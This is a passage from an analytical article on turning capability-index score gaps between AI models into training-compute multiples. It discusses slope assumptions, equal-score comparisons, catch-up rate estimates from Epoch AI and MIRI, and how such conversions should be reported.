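| 12 points (LLaMA) | 56× | 620× | 5,600× |
| 8 points (Llama 3.1) | 420× | 15,000× | 420,000× |

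The highest and lowest multiples differ by a factor of 17 for GPT-5, 90 for Claude Fable 5 and about 420 for Claude Fable 5.2. This spread comes only from the choice of k, with every line assumed to stay straight. At 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the slope between the two largest Llama 3.1 models, the multiple in the last column would be a billion.

The multiples for GPT-5 are also lower than those on Ho and colleagues' scale, by a factor of about 2.7 with Llama 2's slope. Almost all of this difference comes from the change of edition, so an analyst who combines k from the 2025 paper with scores from the 2026 index adds a further error of this size.

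No experiment is likely to check these figures. Llama 3.1-405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so matching Claude Fable 5.2 would take between 4 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, according to the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers could reach the lower figure in about four years, but nobody would use that much compute on 2024 methods.

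There also appears to be no public estimate of the actual training compute of the closed models that led the index in 2026. To calculate an efficiency gain for these models, an analyst would have to guess that figure too, though a compute equivalent doesn't require it.

### Comparing models with equal scores

Analysts can avoid the curve altogether by comparing the compute of models that score the same. Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, has an ECI of 129.0. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released two months later, has 129.1. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Alibaba's methods therefore reached this level of capability with roughly a fifth of the compute Meta used. This comparison doesn't use k or assume linearity, and it holds under any rescaling that keeps the models in order.

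The result is also narrow, because it doesn't show how the two methods compare at a score of 110 or 150. A fivefold difference between two companies in two months is not a rate of progress. To estimate a rate, Ho and colleagues sorted models into capability bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they started with the earliest model that had a compute estimate, then kept each later model that used less compute than any before it. If at least three models remained, they fitted a line to log compute against release date.

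The median yearly reduction in compute across the ten bands was about 10×. The two largest reductions, 300× and 400×, come from overlapping bands that start at 1.2 and 1.3, so they rest largely on the same evidence. The two highest bands, which start at 2.0 and 2.1, both gave 2×.

With a band 0.3 units wide, the result also still depends partly on the curve. The bottom and top of a band differ in compute by a factor of six if k is 0.168, and by a factor of twelve if k is 0.12. If the first model in a band sits near the top and a later one near the bottom, part of the apparent saving in compute comes from the difference in capability. Narrower bands would reduce this error but leave too few models to fit a line.

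The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a larger analysis of the same kind, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It uses models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's compute estimates and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. For each of several score thresholds, it fits a line through the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model had. The median estimate is that the compute needed to reach a threshold fell 16× a year, and a mean that weights the thresholds by judgement is about 60×. The researcher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

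Critics replied that the rates from individual thresholds, which ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, were too far apart to trust. They also suspected that the result depended heavily on a few models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. When the researcher reran the analysis without these two, the weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The two models therefore explain little of the result, but the wide spread remains.

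Other objections are harder to answer. Later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks in the index. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which the comparison leaves out. Because the data lacked weaker early models, GPT-4, which scored 21.5, was the first model recorded at the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20, and this makes the starting compute for the low thresholds too high. The method also picks the model with the least compute at each point, so models whose compute has been underestimated are likely to end up on the line. All of these raise the estimate, while missing closed models can raise or lower it. For example, OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would make the line at that threshold less steep.

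The MIRI analysis measures the rate of catching up, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Distillation helps only the followers, so this rate probably overstates how fast methods improve at the frontier, which is what exp(Δb/k) is meant to measure.

An analyst also can't simply multiply catch-up rates from different years. If the compute needed for a score of 110 falls tenfold in one year, and the compute needed for 130 falls tenfold in the next, the compute needed for either score has not necessarily fallen a hundredfold. Multiplying the rates assumes that each year's improvement reduced the compute needed for both scores by the same factor, which is again the assumption of parallel lines.

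Compute equivalents depend on the curve even when the models being compared used equal training compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU than GPT-3, which used the same training compute. Epoch AI needed the relation between compute and MMLU scores among other GPT models to convert that gain in score into a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

The equal-score results can still be used to check k. Under the relation fitted above, a yearly gain of 10×, the median of Ho and colleagues' bands, corresponds to a k of about 0.15. The MIRI median of 16× corresponds to about 0.14 and its weighted mean of 60× to about 0.105. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, after counting all training compute, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That interval corresponds to a k between 0.25 and 0.11. None of these estimates supports a slope as low as 0.084 over the range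 of models up to 2025. The check is rough because catch-up rates probably exceed frontier rates, which biases the implied k downwards.

### What a careful conversion reports

A compute equivalent means little unless the analyst states the reference family and the range of compute and scores over which its models were measured. The score gap and k should come from the same edition of the index. Stating what the compute figures include also helps, since distillation and reasoning training can change the measured slope.

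The score gap needs its own interval. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new version of the index gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. An analyst with access to the fit could convert each plausible value of the gap into compute, rather than only the average. For Claude Fable 5, the 90% interval of 6.4 points corresponds to a 2.7-fold range in compute with Llama 2's slope and a 6.4-fold range with Llama 3.1's, both much smaller than the 90-fold spread from the choice of slope. The interval also omits errors in the method itself, such as the sensitivity to clipping that Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

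Analysts should convert separately with each family's k, report the results as a range in orders of magnitude, and repeat the calculation with at least one curve that bends. If two models have equal scores and known training compute, analysts should also report the ratio of their compute next to the converted figure, because that ratio does not depend on k.

If the Llama families' scores kept rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take between 67 and 1,100 times more compute, or 1.8 to 3.0 orders of magnitude. If the slope instead fell by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute, the step would take about 220 to 120,000 times more. Both ranges are extrapolations, and the measured models alone support only a lower bound of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for matching GPT-5 with the methods of Llama 3.1.
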